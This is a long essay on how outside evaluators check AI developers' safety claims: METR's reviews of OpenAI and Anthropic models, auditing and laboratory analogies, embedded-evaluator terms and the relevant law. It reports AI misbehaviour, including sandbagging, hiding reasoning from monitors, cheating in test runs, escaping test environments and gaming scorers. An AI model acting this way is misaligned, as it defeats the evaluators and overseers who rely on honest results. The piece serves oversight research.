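METR had introduced the checklist in its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. The public could not see exactly what OpenAI had confirmed. Lucas Sato, writing for METR on the forum LessWrong, said the published report left out some of the checklist's details and specific language.

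When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, it sent OpenAI a checklist on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts five days later. OpenAI stated, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that it had put no direct pressure on the model in training to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. METR published a summary of these statements, noting that it had not independently verified them and assumed they were true.

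METR reviewed 81 transcripts in which it could see the model's chain of thought, partly by hand and partly with an automated monitor, and found no indication that the model had considered sandbagging. This is evidence against sandbagging only if a model that was sandbagging would probably have written something about it. OpenAI's statement about training pressure is one reason to think it would have. If that statement were false, the transcripts would provide very little evidence about whether the model was sandbagging.

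A week into the evaluation, OpenAI also volunteered that a bug might have affected the checkpoint under test and that METR should ideally repeat its runs. METR might never have discovered this on its own, and it repeated the runs for its main results. METR has also continued to ask for information. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received updated answers to key claims from a later questionnaire (METR, 2026).

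The list for Anthropic covered several ways a test could mislead an outsider even if they ran it perfectly. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that no training had silently reduced a relevant ability, that METR knew of every special tool or method needed to get the model's best performance, and that nobody had seen the model sandbag during training. It also asked about the chain of thought, including whether Anthropic had penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating. METR published the questions but not the answers, so a reader cannot tell which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

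Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. In a thread on X, METR attributed the error to internal miscommunication. This seems plausible, since a company that wanted to hide the pressure could have stood by its first answer.

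The corrected answer made METR more doubtful. This kind of pressure could teach a model to leave its motives out of its reasoning, and METR cited the pressure in its main disagreement with Anthropic. A reviewer has more reason to believe an unfavorable answer like this than a reassuring one, because Anthropic had little to gain by inventing it.

METR then tried to check the answers through interviews. It asked to speak to employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, and Anthropic openly asked on its internal messaging system for volunteers with relevant knowledge. METR could arrange private conversations with them and with other employees. This is a good design because employees who haven't read the official answers can't repeat them. But METR had done only one interview by the time it finished the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring about the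 topics that one person knew well.

### Sorting the claims

METR rates claims by the quality of the reasoning and information behind them, and by whether it agrees with them. Readers who want to know whose word they are taking need the claims sorted by who checked them instead. The review and its appendix contain most of the information needed to do this.

| Question | What METR had | Kind of support |
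|---|---|---|
| Is Opus 4 unreliable at long, complex tasks? | Its own earlier measurements, as well as Anthropic's results | Tested by METR, in part |
| Are the redactions small and accurately marked? | Both versions of the report | Checked directly by METR |
| Is Opus 4 a modest step up from earlier models? | Compute estimates and an account of the method behind them | Documents METR saw |
| Do Anthropic's monitors work accurately? | Evidence that Anthropic supplied on request | Documents METR saw |
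| Does Opus 4 lack stable, dangerous goals? | Published tests and samples of their data | Documents METR saw |
| Is Opus 4 unable to hide complex reasoning? | Published tests and an answer about training pressure | Documents, partly assertion |
| Did training silently reduce an ability? | A checklist answer | Assertion |
| Did the model ever sandbag during training? | A checklist answer | Assertion |
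| Had employees reported violations? | A statement by Anthropic | Assertion |

METR did very little new testing for this review. Its measurements of how long a task the Claude models can complete came from other work. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own transcripts of misbehaving models, but concluded after talking to Anthropic's researchers that the behaviours in them were too different from those the monitors were meant to detect. A test with suitable transcripts would have moved that row of the table into the first group.

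"Documents METR saw" includes both samples of test data, which let a reviewer see what the model did, and estimates of compute, which someone at the company worked out. METR had an explanation of the method and some further details, but it says it could not directly verify the estimates. In practice, they are close to assertions, though more detailed, and a company that invented them would have to keep them consistent with the model's published test scores.

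METR openly said on X that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". This weakness matters less if the overall conclusion depends mostly on claims near the top of the table. That was partly true for Opus 4, since METR cited the model's limited abilities as a reason for agreeing with Anthropic despite its doubts. A model that can't carry out a complicated plan is less dangerous whatever its motives. As models become more capable, that reason weakens, and more of the argument has to rest on claims in the lower rows.

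### From 17 minor issues to nine

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant issues. "Significant" means that the issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion.

These figures don't show that Anthropic resolved exactly half of METR's objections, since some issues in the final version were new and Anthropic answered others in conversation. Still, METR says the published risk report addresses many of the points it had raised, so the exchange probably improved the report a good deal.

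It also made the final review a poorer guide to the quality of Anthropic's report before outsiders criticised it. A company that writes a careless first draft and then fixes whatever the reviewer notices can end up with the same short list of issues as a company that was careful. But the careless company's report probably still contains more mistakes that the reviewer missed. If METR finds 60% of the faults in a draft and the company corrects all of those, a draft that had 50 faults will still contain 20, and a draft that had 10 will contain 4.

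METR changed its practice in 2026 by publishing two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version it received on 11 February and one of the version revised by 3 March. The second review omits two significant and six minor issues that appear in the first. In the accompanying post, METR (2026) recommended that readers use the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

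### The reviews of Opus 4.6

The Opus 4.6 report made four general claims and described eight pathways, without the earlier one about leaks. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had stronger reservations about the argument. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, the tests and investigations Anthropic used to look for dangerous goals. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it thought similar behaviour might also have gone undetected.

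This time METR's own tests added to the doubt. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because, as METR warned, it used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring competently with its written reasoning switched off, and METR expected the same of Opus 4.6.

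Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the assessment. METR marked its position on this claim as "uncertain" and kept that verdict in its review of the March version. The claim matters because a favorable assessment is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden misaligned goals from it.

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about specific passages and labelled the places where a private answer had led it to drop or downgrade an objection. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In one private answer, it told METR that the experiments had some methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect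 undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. The version of the public report that METR reviewed did not include this correction.

Another review, by METR, covered the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a survey had been summarized inaccurately. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly that it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months given modest improvements to its tools. Five had initially given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. In correspondence, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have said that, after the follow-ups, 15 people put the chance that the model met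 the threshold below 50%, and one had not answered.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the other weaknesses of the survey. The lowest answer available was "Below 50%", so an employee who thought there was a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as one who thought there was none. Anthropic stated at the top of the survey that it would use the results to help rule a danger level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

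METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR also wrote in February's review that it was more confident in its view of sabotage because Opus 4.6 had already been available for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability.

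Evidence from public use doesn't depend on the developer's word, at least for events that outsiders would notice. How much it adds depends on how likely a dangerous ability would have been to become public. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% suspicion that the model has such an ability. If there was an 80% chance that it would have become public within weeks, a few weeks without any sign of it should reduce her suspicion to about 1%. If the chance was 20%, her suspicion should fall only to about 4%. An ability to automate a whole field of research is probably more like the first case, since thousands of users would be trying to use it. But several of the sabotage pathways are inside Anthropic, where the public would see nothing, and a model waiting for a better opportunity would also show no sign of danger in those weeks.

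A company that needs weeks of public use to establish that a model is safe must release the model before it has that evidence, and it may never get such evidence for a model it uses only internally.

Giving reviewers deeper access can also leave the public with more to take on trust. In November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, based on about 11 weeks of internal company data and interviews with employees. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, by contrast, METR could say that the redacted text had no large influence on its conclusions.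 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts as necessary to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping others speed up. He accepted that they make it "harder for others to check METR's work" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### What a signature would add

METR attributes the checklist answers to Anthropic and names no individual who vouched for them. Suppose Brook sends Alder the question about penalising the chain of thought, and Alder's head of training signs the reply. On the assurance view of testimony, her signature shows who guaranteed the answer. It also gives her a strong reason to ask her colleagues before she answers. Anthropic's wrong answer seems to have come from people misunderstanding one another, so a signatory who checked with colleagues first might have prevented it, while a threat to punish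 liars would not have helped if nobody was lying.

A signature alone probably does little to prevent deliberate deception, because a company willing to lie on an unsigned form can usually find someone to sign it.

Legal liability for false answers would deter lying only to the extent that lies are likely to be discovered. If Alder faced a $100 million penalty for a false answer and a 1% chance of exposure, its expected penalty would be $1 million, which may be less than it would lose by delaying a release. Liability could also make the answers less informative. Alder's lawyers would prefer "we are not aware of any such training" to "there was no such training", and the cautious version can be true simply because nobody looked. Several items on METR's list already cover only what the developer knows or has observed. For sandbagging, METR partly addressed this by also asking Anthropic to confirm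 that it had run monitoring that should have detected the behaviour.

The people most likely to expose a false answer about training are employees who know the true one. METR asked Anthropic to let its staff see the completed checklist so that they could object. The interviews needed different employees, who had not seen the answers. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of violations of its safety policy relating to sabotage. This is again the developer's word, and the lack of reports is weak evidence unless the relevant employees had read the claims, could recognise a false one and felt safe reporting it.

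A false answer is more likely to be reported when more employees know about it. If 20 employees know that an answer is false and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 88%. With only two such employees, it is 19%. If protection against retaliation tripled each one's chance of reporting, that 19% would rise to 51%. Real employees don't decide independently, because the same fear can silence all of them at once, so protection that removed this fear could raise the chance of a report by more than in this example. Protection would also make liability more effective, since a penalty deters a company only if somebody can supply the evidence.

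Very few people, even inside the company, may know some facts about a model. One of METR's questions was whether Opus 4 does an unusual amount of computation between the pieces of text it writes, which might let it reason about sandbagging without leaving a trace in its chain of thought. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers almost the same access as an employee and gave up its right to veto what they publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff can talk to them much as they would to a colleague, except about the details of model architecture, so even these researchers probably depend on Anthropic's word about hidden computation.

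## When may one evaluator rely on another's report?

Suppose a government institute called Cedar has three weeks to write its own report on Alder's coding agent. Brook has already measured how well the agent repairs software, so Cedar would like to use Brook's 64% instead of paying for another 500 runs. Unlike the bank's compliance officer, Cedar's staff could read and understand Brook's transcripts. But Cedar will publish the figure under its own name, and people will blame Cedar if the figure is wrong.

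Financial auditors and testing laboratories routinely have to decide when to rely on another's report, and they have written rules for it. AI evaluators have mostly settled the question through separate contracts with each developer.

### How auditors use other people's work

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries have adopted. ISA 600 covers audits of groups of companies. For example, a London firm might sign the opinion on a manufacturer's accounts while a São Paulo firm audits the manufacturer's Brazilian subsidiary. Before relying on the São Paulo firm, the London firm must establish that the São Paulo auditors will follow the ethical rules, that they are competent and have enough time, and that it can be as involved in their work as it needs to be. If the São Paulo firm is not independent of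 the client, the London firm has to gather the evidence on the subsidiary without that firm's help, because closer supervision does not make up for the lack of independence.

Afterwards the London firm considers what the São Paulo firm has reported and decides how many of its working papers to read. The London firm remains responsible for the whole opinion, and ISA 600 forbids it to mention the São Paulo firm in its own report unless a law requires it to. Naming the other firm could suggest to readers that somebody else is responsible for the Brazilian figures.

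The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator of company audits, also allows the lead auditor to divide responsibility with another firm. The lead auditor's report must then disclose the division and how much of the company the other firm audited. Under either rule, every part of the accounts has a firm responsible for it.

A company's internal auditors have often examined the same records before the outside firm arrives. ISA 610 lets the outside firm use their work only if the internal auditors are competent, hold a position in the company that supports their objectivity, and work systematically with quality control. The outside firm must still redo some of that work, and must do more of the audit itself where the task calls for judgement or the risk of a serious error is high.

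An AI developer's safety team is in much the same position as internal auditors. By analogy, Cedar could accept Alder's count of its test runs after recounting a sample, but would have to decide for itself whether an ambiguous action was a data leak.

Auditors sometimes need an expert from another field, such as a geologist who estimates how much ore is left in a mine. ISA 620 requires the auditor to check the geologist's competence and objectivity, and to learn enough about the field to judge whether the findings are reasonable. She must also consider the geologist's assumptions and methods, and whether the data were complete and accurate. She remains solely responsible for her audit opinion. Hardwig's layperson may defer to an expert whose argument she cannot judge, but an auditor who did that would violate the standard.

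Auditors also collect signed statements from a client's managers, much as METR collects checklist answers from developers. Under ISA 580, these statements are necessary evidence but not sufficient on their own.

If Cedar followed these rules, it would check Brook's independence before considering the 64% figure. The international ethics code for accountants requires safeguards once a public-interest client, such as a listed company, provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row. Alder provides 40% of Brook's income, far above that threshold. Cedar might therefore have to reject a sound measurement. The auditing profession accepts this drawback because a reviewer often can't tell from the files whether a client's money influenced a judgement.

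### How laboratories accept one another's results

A toy importer in Japan can accept a German laboratory's measurement of lead in paint without visiting the laboratory. The international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, covers their impartiality, staff, equipment, methods, records and estimates of uncertainty. An accreditation body assesses the laboratory against this standard for particular tests, so accreditation for measuring lead in paint doesn't extend to testing car brakes. The laboratory also has to compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can, for example by measuring portions of the same sample.

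The importer then has to trust the German accreditation body. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation set up a mutual recognition arrangement in 2000, under which accreditation bodies evaluate one another and agree to accept results from laboratories that other members accredit. The importer relies on a chain of checks, as Hardwig's patient does when asking one doctor to recommend another, but each of the importer's checks has a written standard.

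The laboratory is responsible for everything in its report except information from the customer, which it must mark as such. If the customer picked the sample, the laboratory has to state that its results apply to the sample as received. It can answer for its results on the flake of paint it received, but it doesn't know whether the flake came from the toys in the shop. Brook could similarly state that its results apply to the checkpoint Alder supplied.

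Cedar cannot check whether Brook is accredited, because no body accredits organisations that assess what AI models can do, as The State of AI points out in a commentary. The commentary argues that this is a poor reason to leave things as they are. The first firm to certify anything had no accreditation either. In other industries, buyers first refused to take the seller's word, and their refusal led to funding for criteria, assessors and eventually accreditation.

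The history is encouraging, but a laboratory that measures lead can test itself on a purchased reference sample whose lead content is known. Brook can't do the same, because nobody sells an AI model whose true tendency to leak data is already known. An accreditor could partly fill this gap by training a model with a hidden fault and seeing which evaluators find it. Without such tests, it could check an evaluator's records, competence and independence much more easily than the accuracy of its results.

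### What Cedar would need to find in the report

Cedar could ask for a report with enough information to judge the work. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that an evaluator first state what kind of claim the test is meant to support, because each kind needs a different set-up. To find out how much an agent can do, the evaluator should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user would. To compare two agents, it should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, it should attack them as hard as the adversary in question would.

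A result that is sound for one purpose can therefore be misleading when used for another. Suppose Brook ran Alder's agent and a rival's in the same plain harness, and Alder's agent scored 64%. That score is useful for comparing the two agents, but Cedar would understate the danger if it quoted 64% as the most Alder's agent can achieve. OpenAI recommends describing a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget tested.

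OpenAI asks for six things in a report on an agent's abilities or safeguards, as far as security and confidentiality allow:

- the claim that the evaluation is meant to support
- enough about the tasks for a reader to understand what skills or failures they test
- the model tested, with its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, including tokens, retries, time and cost, and where possible the expected cost of each success
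- the methods used to draw out the result, and how closely the test matches the broader claim
- the checks for cheating, refusals, contamination, evaluation awareness and sandbagging, and how confirmed cases changed the scoring

OpenAI says in a footnote that it has not tried to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, or what a model tends to do. Brook's second report, on whether the agent leaks data, is an evaluation of this kind.

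OpenAI's list doesn't cover who paid the evaluator, how the developer chose it or who approved the text. These matters are central to *Audit Cards*, for which Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 papers and interviewed ten experts to work out what a reader needs. They want a report to describe the auditors, the scope, the methods, the auditors' access and resources, the integrity of the process (including how the auditors were selected and paid), and who reviewed the work. Auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. They should also specify what would make the report out of date, such as substantial further training of the model. This would help Cedar, because Alder may have retrained its agent after Brook tested it.

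Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they covered each item, from 0 for nothing to 2 for comprehensive. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was tested and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. All seven reports by Apollo Research, METR and government institutes scored zero for integrity, so the low average is not just a result of including many developers' reports on their own models, which had no outside auditor to select. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that admitted that nobody had reviewed it, and explained why, could score 2 for review.

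Under the auditors' rules, then, Cedar could not have taken the first step with any of those seven reports without writing to the evaluators. Outside evaluators have since become much more open about their terms. Governments are also working on common rules for disclosure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes principles for developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers, partly so that readers can compare their results.

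### Who can stop a report

Even a complete report can mislead Cedar if the developer decided whether to publish it. In 2026, METR worked under two quite different arrangements within a few months and publicly described both.

METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about it. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential information and not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR reports that the review did not lead it to change any conclusion or soften its tone. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information.

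OpenAI nevertheless had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers this and warned them not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The informal understanding seems to have worked, but METR's conclusions were fairly reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to block them. Readers would learn more about whether the understanding is reliable if it also held for a report that OpenAI disliked.

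METR also relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The model had cheated so often that METR did not consider its own measurement robust, so it based its view of the model's abilities partly on those scores. Under a rule like ISA 610, METR would have had to repeat some of those benchmark tests itself.

The *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR published a month earlier, had looser terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and none had the right to approve the public report. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. However, each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR told readers only about redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information.

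A developer's unannounced exit can distort a report about an industry even if every sentence in the report is true. Suppose five developers join such an exercise, each has a 20% chance of receiving a damning private assessment, and any developer that receives one leaves. At least one developer will leave about 67% of the time, but the published report will never contain a damning assessment. Companies may have good reasons to stay, including curiosity about their own weaknesses, and nothing suggests that anyone left METR's pilot this way. But readers of such a report can't rule out that someone did. If the evaluator named the participants at the start, readers could at least see that a developer had left.

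METR acknowledged that needing to stay on good terms with the companies had affected the exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. An editor might well have cut such claims anyway, but Cedar cannot tell how many there were or whether it would have agreed that they were irrelevant.

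### Moving evaluators inside

The right to publish does little good if the evaluator never sees the important evidence. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

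In a related argument, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier. A misaligned model could do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it, for example by poisoning the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses the model, and an outsider cannot learn about these by sending prompts to a finished model.

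Developers promised embedded evaluators in September 2026. Within days, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions.

Evaluators should have full editorial control, should not belong to a developer or do other significant business with one, and should take no payment that depends on their findings. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to time-limited redactions for a few purposes such as security and privacy. They should also be able to speak directly to the developer's board. They should have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would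 continue after an unflattering report. They should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, with exceptions for customers' data.

The forum has also written a standard, AEF-1, for the terms on which evaluators work. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it. AEF-1 is probably the closest thing AI evaluation has to ISA 600's test of independence, though no accreditor checks whether an evaluator has complied.

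Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators working inside the company try to verify or falsify them, as independent auditors do in other high-stakes industries. This would make a report easier to rely on, because Cedar could see exactly which claims the evaluators had tested. But the developer could also steer the work by leaving out claims it expects to fail. Evaluators could reduce this risk by adding their own claims.

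Such access is not itself evidence about how a system behaves. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title and asks how anyone can ensure that the promised access produces useful results. Suppose that Alder lets Brook read all 100,000 transcripts of its staff using the agent, and that the agent tried to disable a monitor in ten of them. If Brook has time to read only 2,000, chosen at random, it has about an 82% chance of missing all ten. Brook could then truthfully report that it had full access and found nothing, but Cedar would learn very little from that. Cedar also needs to know how Brook searched and how likely that search was to find a problem.

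### What OpenAI's embedded evaluators agreed to

OpenAI's announcement of 16 November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names four assessors. The assessors' own announcements and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that their assignments differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Assignment | Notable term |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, looking for models that work against their developers' control | OpenAI may not demand a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable |
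| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | Six weeks on whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

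Apollo Research will use the method it recommended. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says it will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether subversion occurs during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they get anything beyond the initial models and documents. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reported that if anyone else approaches them, they have to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors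 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that the pilots are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but should also insist that they fall short of Altman's promise. That seems fair. For somebody in Cedar's position, though, whether the restrictions cover facts that Cedar needs matters more than whether OpenAI kept its word.

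The most serious restriction of this kind is probably the one on internal models. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI hasn't released, and it isn't allowed to publish anything about the results. Apollo Research worries most about unreleased models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, so OpenAI's overseers can act on them, but Cedar won't know what Transluce found.

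Under another term, Apollo Research may publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an evaluator who publishes a rumour or a misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the testimony of the people most likely to know about a problem. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which would at least show Cedar where to ask questions. A confirmation from OpenAI would be like a manager's signed statement in an audit, which ISA 580 does not let an auditor treat as enough evidence on its own.

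Transluce will also publish what access it asked for, which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A financial auditor whose client withholds important records has to qualify the opinion or refuse to give one. If enough evaluators adopted Transluce's practice, readers could start to treat AI evaluations with missing evidence similarly.

### Dependence on the host

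Evaluators embedded in a company may get better evidence but be less willing to use it. They work in the company's building, on its computers, with people they come to know, and they need the company to invite them back. Mother Jones objected to OpenAI's programme on these grounds, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine.

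The collapse of the energy company Enron is the usual warning about relying on another evaluator's report. According to Tech Policy Press, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. Arthur Andersen had excellent access to Enron and professional rules to follow, so rules alone do not solve the problem.

Accenture, the consulting firm that is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has a similar conflict. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow the payment if it does not depend on the findings, but not the partnership. This doesn't show that Accenture's work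 will be poor, but a London firm applying ISA 600 would still have trouble using it. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and office space. Transluce still needs OpenAI's agreement for the larger assessment that both hope to begin in early 2027. With a common fund, no single developer could punish an evaluator by cancelling a contract, but the evaluator would still have no right of access.

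Tech Policy Press suggests an older model, in which the inspector is also the insurer. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which was the beginning of TÜV, the German inspection organisation. Such an inspector has a good reason to be strict, because it pays when a boiler it has passed explodes. It is harder to see how this would work for the worst AI risks, since no insurer could cover a global catastrophe, but it might work for leaked data or a damaged computer system.

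Evaluators' personal interests need separate rules. Evaluators may hold shares in a developer they once worked for, or hope to work for the developer they are assessing. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include disclosing conflicts and observing cooling-off periods.

Employees may depend on the developer even more than evaluators do. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one of these two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but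 the fear could make interviews less useful either way. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff, and its protection against retaliation covers the evaluators, but employees who talk to them need the same protection.

Publishing the terms and the refusals seems the most useful safeguard available now. It takes little effort, and Cedar can use it without guessing at anyone's motives. But an evaluator who wants another invitation can ask for less, and then there is no refusal to report. Having several evaluators inside the same company would help, because Cedar could notice that one had asked for something another had not.

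### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord pledging to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. OpenAI describes its November programme as part of keeping that pledge. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and CNBC noted that it remains unsettled who will pay the evaluators, what they may see and whom they will report to. A developer could probably satisfy the accord's wording by hiring a firm that Cedar would consider far too close to that developer.

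The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The commitment to outside evaluation appears in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Act itself does not require every such evaluation to come from an outsider.

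Signatories of the code agree to use qualified, independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions: the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or they looked for suitable evaluators early enough and could not find any. A shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the duty. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. OpenAI could describe the access it gave Transluce as appropriate, and the AI Evaluator Forum could say the same of a senior employee's access.

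California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives Cedar somewhat more reason to trust a developer's published claims, although the penalty is small compared with the revenue from a major model. Another California bill, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that would also take reports of misconduct.

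The state's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A court can order a company to hand over internal messages, which none of the four embedded assessors can demand, but generally only after something has gone wrong.

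## How can a model change its score while it is being tested?

Even if Cedar is satisfied with Brook's independence, its contract with Alder and its right to publish, the 64% may be wrong. Alder's agent can raise its own score during the test without anyone at Alder or Brook knowing. In the earlier example, it copied finished repairs from a forgotten folder. It could also pass the scorer's checks without doing the task, change the code or data that produce the score, or delete the records that would reveal any of this.

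Evaluators define cheating differently. METR uses the word when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, use a broader definition in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They count any case in which a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, even if the model breaks no stated rule.

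### Finding the answers and fooling the scorer

In late 2025 CAISI published the results of a search through its old transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains the method. Three AI reviewers read each transcript alongside notes on the intended solution and gave any suspected cheating a confidence rating from 1 to 10. CAISI kept the cases with an average rating of at least 5, and its staff checked every successful one by hand.

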